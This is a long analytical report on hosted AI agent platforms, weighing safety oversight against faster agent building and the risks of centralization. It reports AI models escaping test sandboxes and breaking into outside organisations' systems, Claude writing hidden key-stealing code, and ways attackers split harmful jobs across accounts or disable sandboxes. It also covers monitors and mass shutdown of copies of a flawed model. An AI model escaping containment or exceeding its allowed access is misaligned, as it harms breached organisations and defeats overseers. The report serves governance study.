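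Many builders and users make poor decisions about agent safety. Hayum and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source platform that became popular in January 2026 and lets an agent act continually on a user's behalf. They call such agents "often insecure, misusable, and unreliable, yet widely adopted". The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, lists unsafe configuration among its four main concerns in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). If a builder leaves out strong authentication, for example, an attacker who manipulates one prompt could cause a much wider breach.

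Credential handling is one example of what a specialist can do about this. Anthropic keeps access tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead of relying on narrow permissions, and calls this "the structural fix". OpenAI's post on the April 2026 version of its kit similarly advises that "Agent systems should be designed assuming prompt-injection and exfiltration attempts", where exfiltration means smuggling data out. OpenAI says builders get its sandbox support "out of the box" instead of having to assemble it themselves.

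Specialists can misconfigure an agent's surroundings too. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic's own agents reached live systems during tests. The test configurations had safeguards reduced or switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence about the platform that customers use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* draws a related lesson from the company's experience: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". Widely used isolation software held up well, but newer parts that Anthropic had written around it sometimes did not.

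This lesson arguably counts even more against home-made harnesses, which are mostly new code that few people have tested. A large developer can also put far more people on the problem. Few builders employ even 150 engineers in total, which is about how many product engineers Anthropic temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to eSecurity Planet.

But builders can share good security code without sharing a host. OpenAI's remark about prompt injection concerned a kit that builders run themselves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also argues for designing security once, but its argument is about open protocols such as MCP, which it says let people build security into common infrastructure instead of patching it together for each deployment. Hosting does take some decisions away from builders who might get them wrong, but it leaves them others, such as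 which internet addresses the sandbox can contact. Hayum and colleagues doubt that any one configuration would suit every agent.

### One repair for every agent

Suppose a harness is found to let one customer's agent read another's files. If the harness is part of a kit, the developer publishes a fix and each builder has to install it. Some will take months, and older projects may have no one maintaining them. If the developer hosts the harness, it can fix the code on its own servers. OpenAI presents this kind of maintenance as a benefit of the Agents API, although its examples are performance improvements, such as better handling of long sessions.

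A faulty update would spread just as quickly. Even without one, agents built from the same components could share the same weaknesses, as Chan and colleagues warned in 2024. An example from the 2025 paper shows how far a fault in shared infrastructure can spread and how slowly people repair it when no one is in charge. Internet companies use a protocol called BGP to tell one another where to send traffic, but BGP does not check whether their announcements are true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that adoption of a version that can verify announcements has been slow. Thousands of networks have to make that change separately, whereas the operator of a hosted harness can fix a fault for everyone.

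Even so, a fix to the hosted harness may not reach every agent. OpenAI describes access to the harness's new capabilities as "versioned". If customers can stay on an older version, OpenAI has to fix that version as well. A fix to the harness also does not correct a fault in a sandbox that the customer runs.

### A customer the developer can cut off

People harmed by an agent may not know whose it is. Chan and colleagues discuss a remedy called identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent's actions. They compare it to a car's license plate. The public need not learn the owner's name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. A hosted platform already has some of what this requires, because it can connect an account to a log of what the agent did.

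*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to make that connection from the outside. An investigator places distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for that text. The method doesn't require every agent to register in advance, but it needs a vendor with records to search.

However, an account identifies the person behind it less reliably than a license plate does. It may lead only to a pseudonym, or to a builder whose product has thousands of users of its own. Attackers can also divide a harmful job among many accounts so that the activity on each looks innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that comparing activity across accounts catches such attacks earlier. This favors a company with many customers, but the company can compare their model traffic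 without hosting their agents.

Developers could close accounts long before they sold hosted runtimes, but hosting increases how much a banned customer loses. Builders with their own harness may be able to switch to another company's model the same day, while customers of a hosted runtime first have to rebuild the agent somewhere else. That would seriously disrupt an ordinary business, which is also the kind of customer most likely to heed a warning, but it may only delay a determined criminal.

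### Whom the defaults protect

Many of the protections described so far defend the customer against outsiders. Anthropic divides the risks of agents into three kinds: users who direct an agent to do something harmful, models that take harmful actions no one asked for, and outside attackers. A credential vault mainly defends against attackers. It does little about customers who mean to do harm, because they choose the goal and supply the credentials themselves. A hosted ChaosGPT, for example, would run in the same well-isolated sandbox as any other agent, and its Twitter password would be hard to steal.

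Anthropic's partial answer is that a boundary works whatever the cause of the trouble. If credentials never enter the sandbox, a model can't copy them from there, whether it is misaligned or following a planted instruction. This matters for misalignment because a model with stolen tokens could start new sessions without the restrictions on its current one. The boundary doesn't prevent harm that a model can do with the tools it already has, as in the example of the deleted emails.

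The reply is weakest for misuse, because the customer sets many of the boundaries. The developer then has to rely on its classifiers, usage rules and account bans, which it could also apply to a plain API. Hosting would help if it gave the developer better information for those safeguards or more time to apply them. A platform can protect its customers very well and still do little to protect other people from them, and calling both kinds of protection "safeguards" can obscure the difference.

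### The sellers' interest

The companies that make this case also profit from the platforms. Anthropic launched its hosted runtime with a promise to get agents into production ten times faster. The launch post lists "trusted governance" as a feature, meaning limited permissions, identity management and records of what the agent did, all for the customer's benefit. OpenAI's launch post for the Agents API is about performance, convenience and long sessions, and does not mention watching for misuse. OpenAI earns money from the tokens and tools that agents use, so it loses revenue whenever it stops an agent.

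Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply as much oversight as society needs. They compare AI companies to social media companies, which have not given users fine-grained control over sensational content, perhaps because it keeps people looking at advertisements. An AI company might likewise hesitate to let users restrict agent activities that it profits from, such as purchases.

Anthropic replies in its NIST submission that market incentives and security broadly align, because large companies and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. This argument is convincing for protections that customers want to buy, but it doesn't explain why a company would pay to protect strangers from a profitable customer. Anthropic also warns there against letting a few gatekeepers control the tools that agents use, so it does not favor centralizing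 everything.

A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and the independent researchers support parts of it. Hayum and colleagues agree that deployment affects risk, and Chan and colleagues agree that whoever runs an agent can see more of what it does. But neither group compared hosted agents with similar agents that builders ran themselves, which is the evidence most needed to support the case.

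### What would show that the view is right

If central platforms do bring agents inside safeguards, several things should be observable:

1. Developers catch harmful runs that they would have missed from model traffic alone, and catch them in time. Pramod and colleagues offer a useful standard: the first alarm should come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of its goal.
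2. With the same model and similar tasks, attackers succeed less often against hosted agents than against agents in builders' own harnesses. The comparison has to allow for the possibility that more careful companies choose hosting.
3. After someone finds a serious flaw, hosted agents are safe within hours or days, while many copies of a kit remain vulnerable.
4. Developers stop harmful customers and misbehaving models as well as outside attackers, and the customers they ban don't simply return under new names.
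5. Agents that would otherwise run elsewhere move onto the platforms. If the platforms mostly attract people who would not have built an agent at all, the agents outside the safeguards stay where they are and the total number grows.

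## The case that they mainly speed the spread of agent building

The agent loop was easy to write in 2023, but it took skilled engineers months to turn it into a reliable service. The shortage of this skill acted as an unintended safety measure because it limited the number of agents and the amount of important work people gave them.

On this view, the platforms remove that limit and put little in its place. Most of the people they attract are new builders, so the older, unsupervised agents remain unsupervised. The developers' methods also spread to people who never use a developer's servers. And as agents get safer, people use more of them and give them riskier work.

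No one seems to have published this argument as a whole. The claims about speed come from the developers and their customers. Economists and governance researchers have argued that a safer technology can lead to more accidents, but they were not writing about agent kits.

### How much faster building has become

Anthropic quotes customers of its hosted runtime to support its promise to cut months of work to days. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, deployed each of its specialist agents for sales, marketing, finance and other departments within a week. Sentry, which makes bug-finding software, took weeks instead of months to add an agent that writes the fixes. One customer reports cutting development time tenfold, and another built a meeting-preparation agent three times faster than before.

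OpenAI says a builder can create a "production-ready agent in a single API call". One of its customers, Long Lake, reports setting up agents "in hours" for businesses ranging from home services to architecture.

The sellers picked these customers, and the testimonials don't explain how anyone measured the time saved. The single call also doesn't cover the work of connecting tools and deciding what the agent may do. Even a threefold gain would still matter if it held widely.

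However, most of the named customers are technology companies with their own engineers. Their figures show existing builders working faster, but give little evidence of whether new people have started building. Vibecode is a more relevant example, because its customers describe an app in words and get a working one back. It says that setup that once took its users weeks or months is now at least ten times faster, and it predicts "a surge of AI-native applications".

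### The harness leaves the platform

OpenAI also gives away the Codex harness, which is behind its hosted runtime. The harness is under the Apache-2.0 license, according to Open Source For You's *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Harness Framework* (2026), so anyone may change it, build it into a product and sell the result. OpenAI's *Open Source* page lists the command-line program and the SDK as open, and the web version and the code editor extension as closed.

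OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains how to connect the harness to models from the French developer Mistral, to models on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, or to an open model on the user's computer. Since February 2026, the model's server has had to accept requests in OpenAI's Responses API format, according to *Codex CLI Custom Model Providers* (Vaughan, 2026). If the model runs locally, OpenAI receives no model traffic to check. The user can also switch off the sandbox and the approval requests in a settings file.

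This matters more if a good harness greatly improves a model's performance. Bonamy and Choi (2026), in *Codex as a platform*, report that keeping the model's earlier reasoning available and condensing old context together raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3%, and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI chose this example to promote its harness, and the gain may be smaller on other tasks or with weaker models. But the result suggests that publishing a harness can pass on a good deal of capability.

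DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further and opened the code of its harness on 13 August 2026 under the permissive MIT license, according to noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026). DeepSeek describes the release as a developer preview in which builders can replace any part, including the model, the sandbox and the agent loop. Builders can replace the loop by changing one entry in a configuration file.

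DeepSeek Harness calls DeepSeek's models by default, but a builder can point it at any server that follows OpenAI's request format. CometAPI, which sells access to models, also got it working with Anthropic's and Google's formats. When noze examined the code, it had no built-in way to run a model locally, but a builder could connect a separate program that serves one in a compatible format. Because DeepSeek publishes both its models and its harness, a builder can run a complete agent that no developer can watch or stop. DeepSeek has reported more than a million daily users of the harness, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*.

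### How safer agents could do more harm

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, so people used engines for more tasks. Economists call this a rebound, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) applies the idea to AI's use of energy and other resources. Safety improvements can also cause a rebound. A 1975 study by Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

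Applied to agents, the argument is that total harm depends on the number of runs as well as the average harm per run. If safeguards halve the average harm per run, total harm still rises when the number of runs more than doubles. If they cut it by 90%, total harm rises only when the number of runs grows more than tenfold.

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) works through a simple model of why people might respond this strongly. Someone else does an amount of safety work, S. An AI lab then decides how much capability, C, to deploy, knowing that more capability brings more benefit and more risk of catastrophe. Its expected value is:

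```
e^(−C/S) × (C + k)
```

The first part is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which falls as C increases and rises as S increases. The second is the value to the lab if there is no catastrophe. The constant k is how much better having no AI is than having a catastrophe.

Adding capability raises the second part at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab does best where these rates are equal, so it chooses C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k. When S is above k, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises.

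Suppose k is 1. If S is also 1, the lab deploys nothing and there is no risk. If S is 2, it deploys, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 61%. If S is 4, that chance is about 47%. The extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely because the lab uses it to justify deploying much more.

Trammell points out that the result is so extreme partly because the model puts no ceiling on the benefit from more capability. Aircraft are a more realistic case. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, no one would fly and there would be fewer crashes, so early improvements increased total crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, and airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly. If agents follow the same path, the platforms could raise total harm for some years and lower it later.

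The argument also requires that risk is holding people back. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of rival states. When the rivals are not deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than expected, or even backfires, because the states become more willing to use them. This effect is smaller if the states would have used the technologies anyway. Trammell guessed in 2024 that safety worries were not yet restraining AI developers much, but could do so once the systems became more powerful.

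Builders and their employers may already be more cautious than the labs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company deciding how much AI to deploy. A more capable system is more productive, but it also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. If breaches are costly enough, the company may respond to a better system by using less of it. Measures that limit the losses from a breach make this response less common. In this model, a platform with good security therefore removes one reason for companies to hold back. The paper doesn't measure how many companies would hold back for this reason.

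Many of the platforms' protections, such as the credential vault, protect the customer. They reduce builders' risk, which encourages them to run more agents, but each run remains as dangerous to other people as before. The rebound argument is strongest for these protections, because any increase in use means more harm to others, even if it is smaller than the doubling or tenfold growth in the earlier examples.

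*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales of model access on the OpenRouter marketplace and Microsoft's cloud. Its preliminary estimate is that a 1% price cut goes with slightly more than 1% more use in the short run, which it interprets as a sign that any rebound is limited.

At that rate, halving the price would still roughly double use, enough to cancel out a halving of the harm per run. But the estimate compares companies that sell the same model. Part of it reflects customers switching between sellers, so the response of the whole market is probably smaller. The estimate also covers only short-term responses to token prices, whereas the platforms mainly save engineers' time, and a company may take months to decide to build an agent because of that saving. The study therefore doesn't settle the matter.

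People can also respond to safer agents by giving them more important work. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, describes a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and falls further. The paper argues that AI safety measures would do similar harm if it were certain that the system would eventually fail, that failure would be worse the more powerful the system was, and that the measures would only postpone failure until the system was more powerful. A reliable platform could similarly keep small failures rare until companies had given agents control of something vital. But few people would accept all three assumptions as certain, and a delay also gives people time to learn how to prevent the failure.

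### Would builders have got there anyway?

LangChain and AutoGPT appeared before any major developer sold a harness, and they became popular before they worked well. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, drew on this history in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He noted that within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently found that models do better when they write out their reasoning. He doubted that ideas like these depended much on any one group.

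The same reasoning applies to the newer harnesses. If OpenAI had kept Codex closed, it would probably have delayed skilled builders very little, because they could have used OpenHands or Aider, two open-source coding agents that noze compares with DeepSeek's.

This reply is weaker for everyone else. A free code library is of little use to a company with no one who can run it, and the platforms are supposed to make builders of such companies. The developers also can't claim both that they save customers months of work and that they have no effect on when agents arrive.

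If builders would have made these agents anyway, as the reply claims, then hosting them adds oversight without adding agents, which also helps the case for central platforms. Otherwise, the developers' safeguards have to make up for risks that the platforms created.

### The case for having agents early

Christiano also gave a reason not to mind if agents arrive sooner. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, he argued, the models would have unused abilities, which he called an overhang. A small investment later could then suddenly make AI much more capable. Investing early would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower.

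He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents in 2023 would slow it down by about half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day later, when systems were very powerful, would be worth at least twice as much as a day in 2023, because more people would be working on the risks, with systems closer to the dangerous ones, and governments would be responding to abilities they could see. On these guesses, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost in 2023, so the acceleration does about as much good as harm.

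Christiano leaned slightly towards thinking it was good overall, because agents at the time worked through steps that a person could read and judge. One commenter on the post agreed that sharing information was worthwhile but doubted this last point. They expected developers to train models on whole tasks by trial and error, so that more planning would happen inside the model. Experience with early agents would then be a poorer guide to later ones.

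The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that an overhang remained in August 2026, since changes to the harness alone nearly tripled a model's score. But Christiano assumed in his estimate that few people were investing in agents. He noted that speeding up an area that already gets heavy investment tends to slow later progress less, or not at all. With OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and DeepSeek now competing to supply harnesses, his argument offers less support for speeding up agents than it did in 2023.

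He was also defending the publication of what agents can and can't do, rather than the sale of agent platforms. He guessed that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration, but said he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately for the sake of safety. Selling an agent platform doesn't by itself give the public that information. The record of a failed run usually stays with the developer or the customer, and outsiders can learn from it only if one of them publishes it.

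## The case that central control is itself a danger

Some critics object to central control of agents even if it works as its supporters hope. One worry is that a company that runs people's agents can steer them for its own benefit and decide who may build them. Another is that when thousands of agents share a host, a single fault or break-in can reach them all. A third is that if a model has a hidden misalignment, hosting puts many copies of it in one place, monitored by the company that made it.

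### Agents that serve the platform

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the fullest version of the argument about power in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They distinguish between kinds of intermediary. A lawyer is supposed to act only for the side they represent. An online marketplace deals with both buyers and sellers, takes a share, and decides what they can do there. eBay, for instance, detects and blocks users' attempts to swap contact details. Kapoor and colleagues call an agent that works like the marketplace a "platform agent". An "agent advocate" would work like the lawyer, acting only for its user, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

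Much of the steering they fear is commercial. Someone who sends an agent to buy a kettle doesn't see the kettles it rejected, so the company behind the agent could favor its own products or those of sellers who pay. An agent that reads the news for someone also chooses what to pass on and how to present it. Online advertising relies on patterns across huge numbers of people and has little effect on most of them. An agent that had handled a person's mail, shopping and reading for years could tailor its persuasion to that person.

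Kapoor and colleagues also expect companies to build their own rules into agents and enforce them before the user can act, whether or not the rules are legitimate. Supporters of central platforms want this same mechanism. A check that stops an agent from committing fraud could also stop it from helping a user move to a competitor, so the important questions are who chose the rule and whether anyone can challenge it.

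Most of the evidence cited comes from older platforms, such as Google, which has close to 90% of online search. The warning about platform agents was a prediction, with no cited case of one steering its user. OpenAI's Dots, which came out later, fit that warning fairly well, since OpenAI runs an agent that shops and handles messages for its user. The hosted runtimes fit it less well, because a builder writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools. A business that caught its agent favoring the developer's products would also have good reason to leave, though it might not notice a slight preference in the model.

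Leaving could also be hard, because a personal agent learns about its user over years and a replacement would have to start again. Kapoor and colleagues want data portability laws, which let people take their data to another company, to cover agents from the start. Portability may work better for agents than for social networks, because much of what an agent remembers is stored text that another company's model could read. Builders may have to rebuild an agent even if they want to stay, as OpenAI's closure of Agent Builder showed.

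Kapoor and colleagues discuss several serious objections to agent advocates. Platforms have more engineers and better security. A company that sells agent advocates also needs profits and may later change sides. Earlier attempts to decentralize the internet often failed. Criminals could use agent advocates too, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that an economy without central platforms would be riskier. They propose identity binding and clearinghouses, which are independent servers that would check transactions between agents for fraud and manipulation. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearinghouse that every agent had to use would still be a single point of failure, and someone would have to run it.

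### Who may build, and at what price

A change to Claude subscriptions in April 2026 tested developers' power over builders. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, announced late on a Friday that subscriptions would no longer cover use in outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that people could still run Claude in those tools but had to pay through the API or a new pay-as-you-go scheme. The Next Web (2026) reports that the change took effect on 4 April, the day after the announcement, and that Anthropic planned to extend it to all outside harnesses within weeks.

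Cherny cited limited capacity and said Anthropic had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, but an agent can run all night. The Decoder agrees that flat prices don't suit agents that run nonstop, and reports that Anthropic gave affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The decision angered builders. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, in February, called it a betrayal of open-source developers, and some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web.

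The cost increase supports both sides. It hurt people who had planned around the old price, but anyone whose bill rose 50-fold had been getting far more usage than their subscription fee would have bought at API rates. Still, the new terms favored Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, because subscribers could keep using it at the flat price. That gave them a reason to choose it even if another harness was better or safer.

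In May, Anthropic partly reversed the decision. Subscribers would get a monthly credit, metered separately, to spend in outside harnesses, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI tried to win heavy users over to Codex.

Anthropic didn't need a hosted runtime to do any of this, since a developer can set its model's price no matter who runs the harness. It can also choose its customers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that in October, Anthropic expanded a program that lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards. Vetting makes sense because the same abilities would help attackers, but it leaves a private company to decide which defenders get the best tools.

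Kapoor and colleagues call closed models "too fragile a foundation" for agent advocates because the companies that own the models can change strategy. They want capable open models and public computing power to run them. A developer's change of strategy would not affect an agent built that way, but no developer could stop the agent if it did harm.

### One fault, many agents

Suppose 1,000 agents are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about ten are down at any moment. If they all depend on one host, usually none are down, but 1% of the time all 1,000 are. The average number down is the same, but the shared failure is worse when agents could otherwise stand in for one another, or when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. One delivery company can manage for an hour without its scheduling agent more easily than a whole city can manage without all of its agents.

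Anthropic had a failure of this kind on 29 September 2026. Its status log, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), records errors from 14:00 UTC across the chat site, the API, Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Engineers brought these under control at 14:36. A second fault kept many people from signing in, uploading files or starting Claude Code and Cowork sessions, and most services didn't recover until 14:59. Some messages sent during that hour may be lost. The log doesn't list Managed Agents among the affected services.

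The first fault also affected builders who ran their own harness, because some API requests failed. The second mostly stopped things those builders didn't need, such as signing in to Anthropic's products. Hosting therefore adds parts that can fail, but the model is already a shared point of failure. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records almost three hours of errors on 24 August that affected both the API and Anthropic's own products. Another incident on 23 November affected all the current Claude models, and IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) puts its length at 78 minutes.

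Some of these failures are mild. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about one request in ten failed during a two-hour incident in June. A harness that retried failed requests would usually have got through. In a longer outage, a builder with a portable harness could switch to another company's model, but a customer of a developer's own runtime would have to wait unless it had a second version of the agent ready elsewhere.

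A faulty update can do damage for longer because the agent keeps working, but less well. Claude Code users complained through much of March and April 2026 that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Willison (2026) quotes its account of one of them. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so they would resume faster. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

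InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms varied widely because each of the three changes affected different users at different times. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. Builders who had written their own loop around the plain API were unaffected. Those who used the Claude Agent SDK were affected even though they ran it on their own machines, because the bugs were in code that the SDK shared with Anthropic's products.

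This weakens one argument for hosting, that a developer can repair a harness for everyone at once. The developer first has to find out what is wrong, and here that took weeks. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for explaining nothing for seven weeks while users assumed the problem was their own.

### The October intrusion at Anthropic

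A host also attracts attackers, since it holds many customers' credentials and session logs. In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier, got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's program for outside researchers who look for vulnerabilities.

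The agents entered through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms that the agents accessed a limited set of systems, but says they did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

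They did reach some customer information. South Korean journalists 서 and 최 (2026) report in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* that it covered about 100 business accounts in their country and included names, email addresses, account numbers, subscription tiers, and usage and spending figures.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up before turning to the business software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access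 to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

Anthropic discovered the intrusion on 10 October, two days after it began. It told South Korea's privacy regulator on 31 October and its customers on 7 November, according to *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (서 and 최, 2026). South Korean law generally allows 72 hours for each notice. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November. Anthropic did not answer the journalists' questions about the delay.

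The intrusion is weak evidence about hosted agents, because none of these accounts describes Cathedral reaching a customer's agent, a credential vault or a session log. If Anthropic is right about the failed first attempt, its own software was harder to break into than the office software around it. Other companies have the same weakness. In Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, calls outside apps connected to company systems a huge problem for everyone. But Anthropic's customers waited four weeks to hear about this break-in, whereas a builder that runs its own agents can investigate one as soon as it notices it.

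### Many copies of one model

A model may have a tendency to misbehave that pre-release tests missed, perhaps because it shows up only in rare circumstances. Every copy of the model has the same weights and so the same tendency. If a widely shared document or an unusual error message triggered it, thousands of agents could misbehave at about the same time.

This could happen wherever the copies run, but hosting makes them more alike. They share a harness, and often the same tools and sandbox setup, so whatever triggers this behavior in one agent is more likely to trigger it in the others. A hosted agent that escaped its sandbox might also be able to reach other customers' agents, while a builder's laptop would probably have none to reach.

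The same arrangement makes the agents easier to stop. The host knows which sessions are running and can end them all without asking anyone. If builders run the harnesses, the developer can only cut off the model. Scripts already running will continue, and if a builder gets the model through a cloud company, that company may have to act too. These delays could matter a great deal in a fast-moving failure.

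A shutdown also becomes more expensive as more businesses depend on the host. A company that has to halt thousands of customers' agents because of an ambiguous warning will be tempted to wait for better evidence. Someone also has to notice the problem, and on most hosted runtimes the developer holds the session logs. The developer also made the model, earns money from it and would suffer if the problem became public. If it uses another copy of the same model to read the logs, that copy may have the same flaw.

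In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face had raised the alarm, and OpenAI confirmed its responsibility five days later, The Record reports. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organizations, the earliest in April, according to McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that nobody had detected the break-ins at the time.

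The Record reports that Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself blamed misalignment as well as security faults. These cases show that a developer can hold a complete record of a serious incident for months without noticing it. They don't show how well anyone monitors customers' agents, because they arose in the companies' own tests.

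They also show how much outsiders depend on a developer being willing to look for problems and publish them. In August, Anthropic revealed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but anyone else would have struggled to find out.

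### Portability, competition and outside audit

Portable kits protect customers well against lock-in and long outages, and self-hosting gives them a record they can examine without the developer's help. Neither protects much against a hidden flaw in the model, because the agent still calls the same model, and the strongest public models come from only three companies.

Competition helped in the dispute over subscriptions. Within about six weeks Anthropic had restored some support for outside harnesses, while OpenAI was courting the users Anthropic had annoyed. But competition works best on things customers notice, such as prices and outages, and few would notice an agent that steered them slightly. Some customers would also prefer the company that watched them least, so competition could weaken useful safeguards as well as unfair terms. Portability has the same drawback, since the tools that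 help an honest business leave an expensive platform are just as helpful to a criminal leaving a strict one.

An outside audit would leave the host in control but check how it uses that control. Auditors could test whether agents favor sellers who pay, read samples of the logs and confirm that an emergency shutdown works. They would need access to customers' data, which many customers would resist. Kapoor and colleagues mentioned external audits as one way to regulate platforms, with the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model, but thought the United States was unlikely to follow.

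An auditor would also need terms that the audited company doesn't control. Cathedral tested Anthropic under Anthropic's own rules, and Anthropic now says Cathedral broke them. South Korea's regulator doesn't need Anthropic's permission to investigate. But it can fine Anthropic at most 30 million won (about $20,000) for each of the two late notices, which is too little to matter to a company of that size.

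## What a developer can see and stop when it runs the agent

A sceptic could argue that hosting adds little to safety. Even when a builder runs the harness, the agent's instructions, the results of its earlier tool calls and each new action it proposes already pass through the developer's servers.

This is mostly right about what reaches the developer. But to catch a harmful run, the developer also has to work out which calls belong together, and it may need a record to go back to. Its contract with the customer has to let it read that record, and a person or an automated system has to read it. The developer then needs a way to stop the agent.

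### A million tool calls on the plain API

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn about agents without hosting them. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each call along with the instructions and conversation behind it, and rated how risky the action was and how independently the agent was acting, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

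Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person's approval, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. People were involved in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

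These figures are rough. Anthropic checked Claude's judgments and found that they sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, so it treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. It also notes that an agent that looks unsupervised may have a reviewer later in the customer's own system, where API traffic would not show it.

Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real. In the riskiest group of calls among its published examples, Claude built hidden ways to steal API keys and disguised them as ordinary features. Anthropic believes many calls of this kind were security tests. When Claude ordered a financial trade, Anthropic had no way to know whether the trade took place.

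It also had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions, so it studied each tool call individually. For example, it could see an agent fetch a patient's medical record but could not follow what the agent did over the next hour.

This gap is smaller than it sounds, because many harnesses resend the whole history with every call. If the agent that works out employees' salaries reads all the budget documents and offer letters itself, its last request to the model contains them all, and a classifier that checks only that request could spot the problem. The developer loses this full view when the harness replaces old material with a summary, gives each document to a different subagent, or sends some steps to another company's model. Harnesses are most likely to do these things in long, ambitious runs.

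Anthropic could follow entire sessions in Claude Code, which let it measure patterns it could not have seen in isolated tool calls. It found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

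But Claude Code often runs on the user's own computer. Anthropic wrote the harness, so it could link the requests without hosting the harness itself.

### Labels on each call

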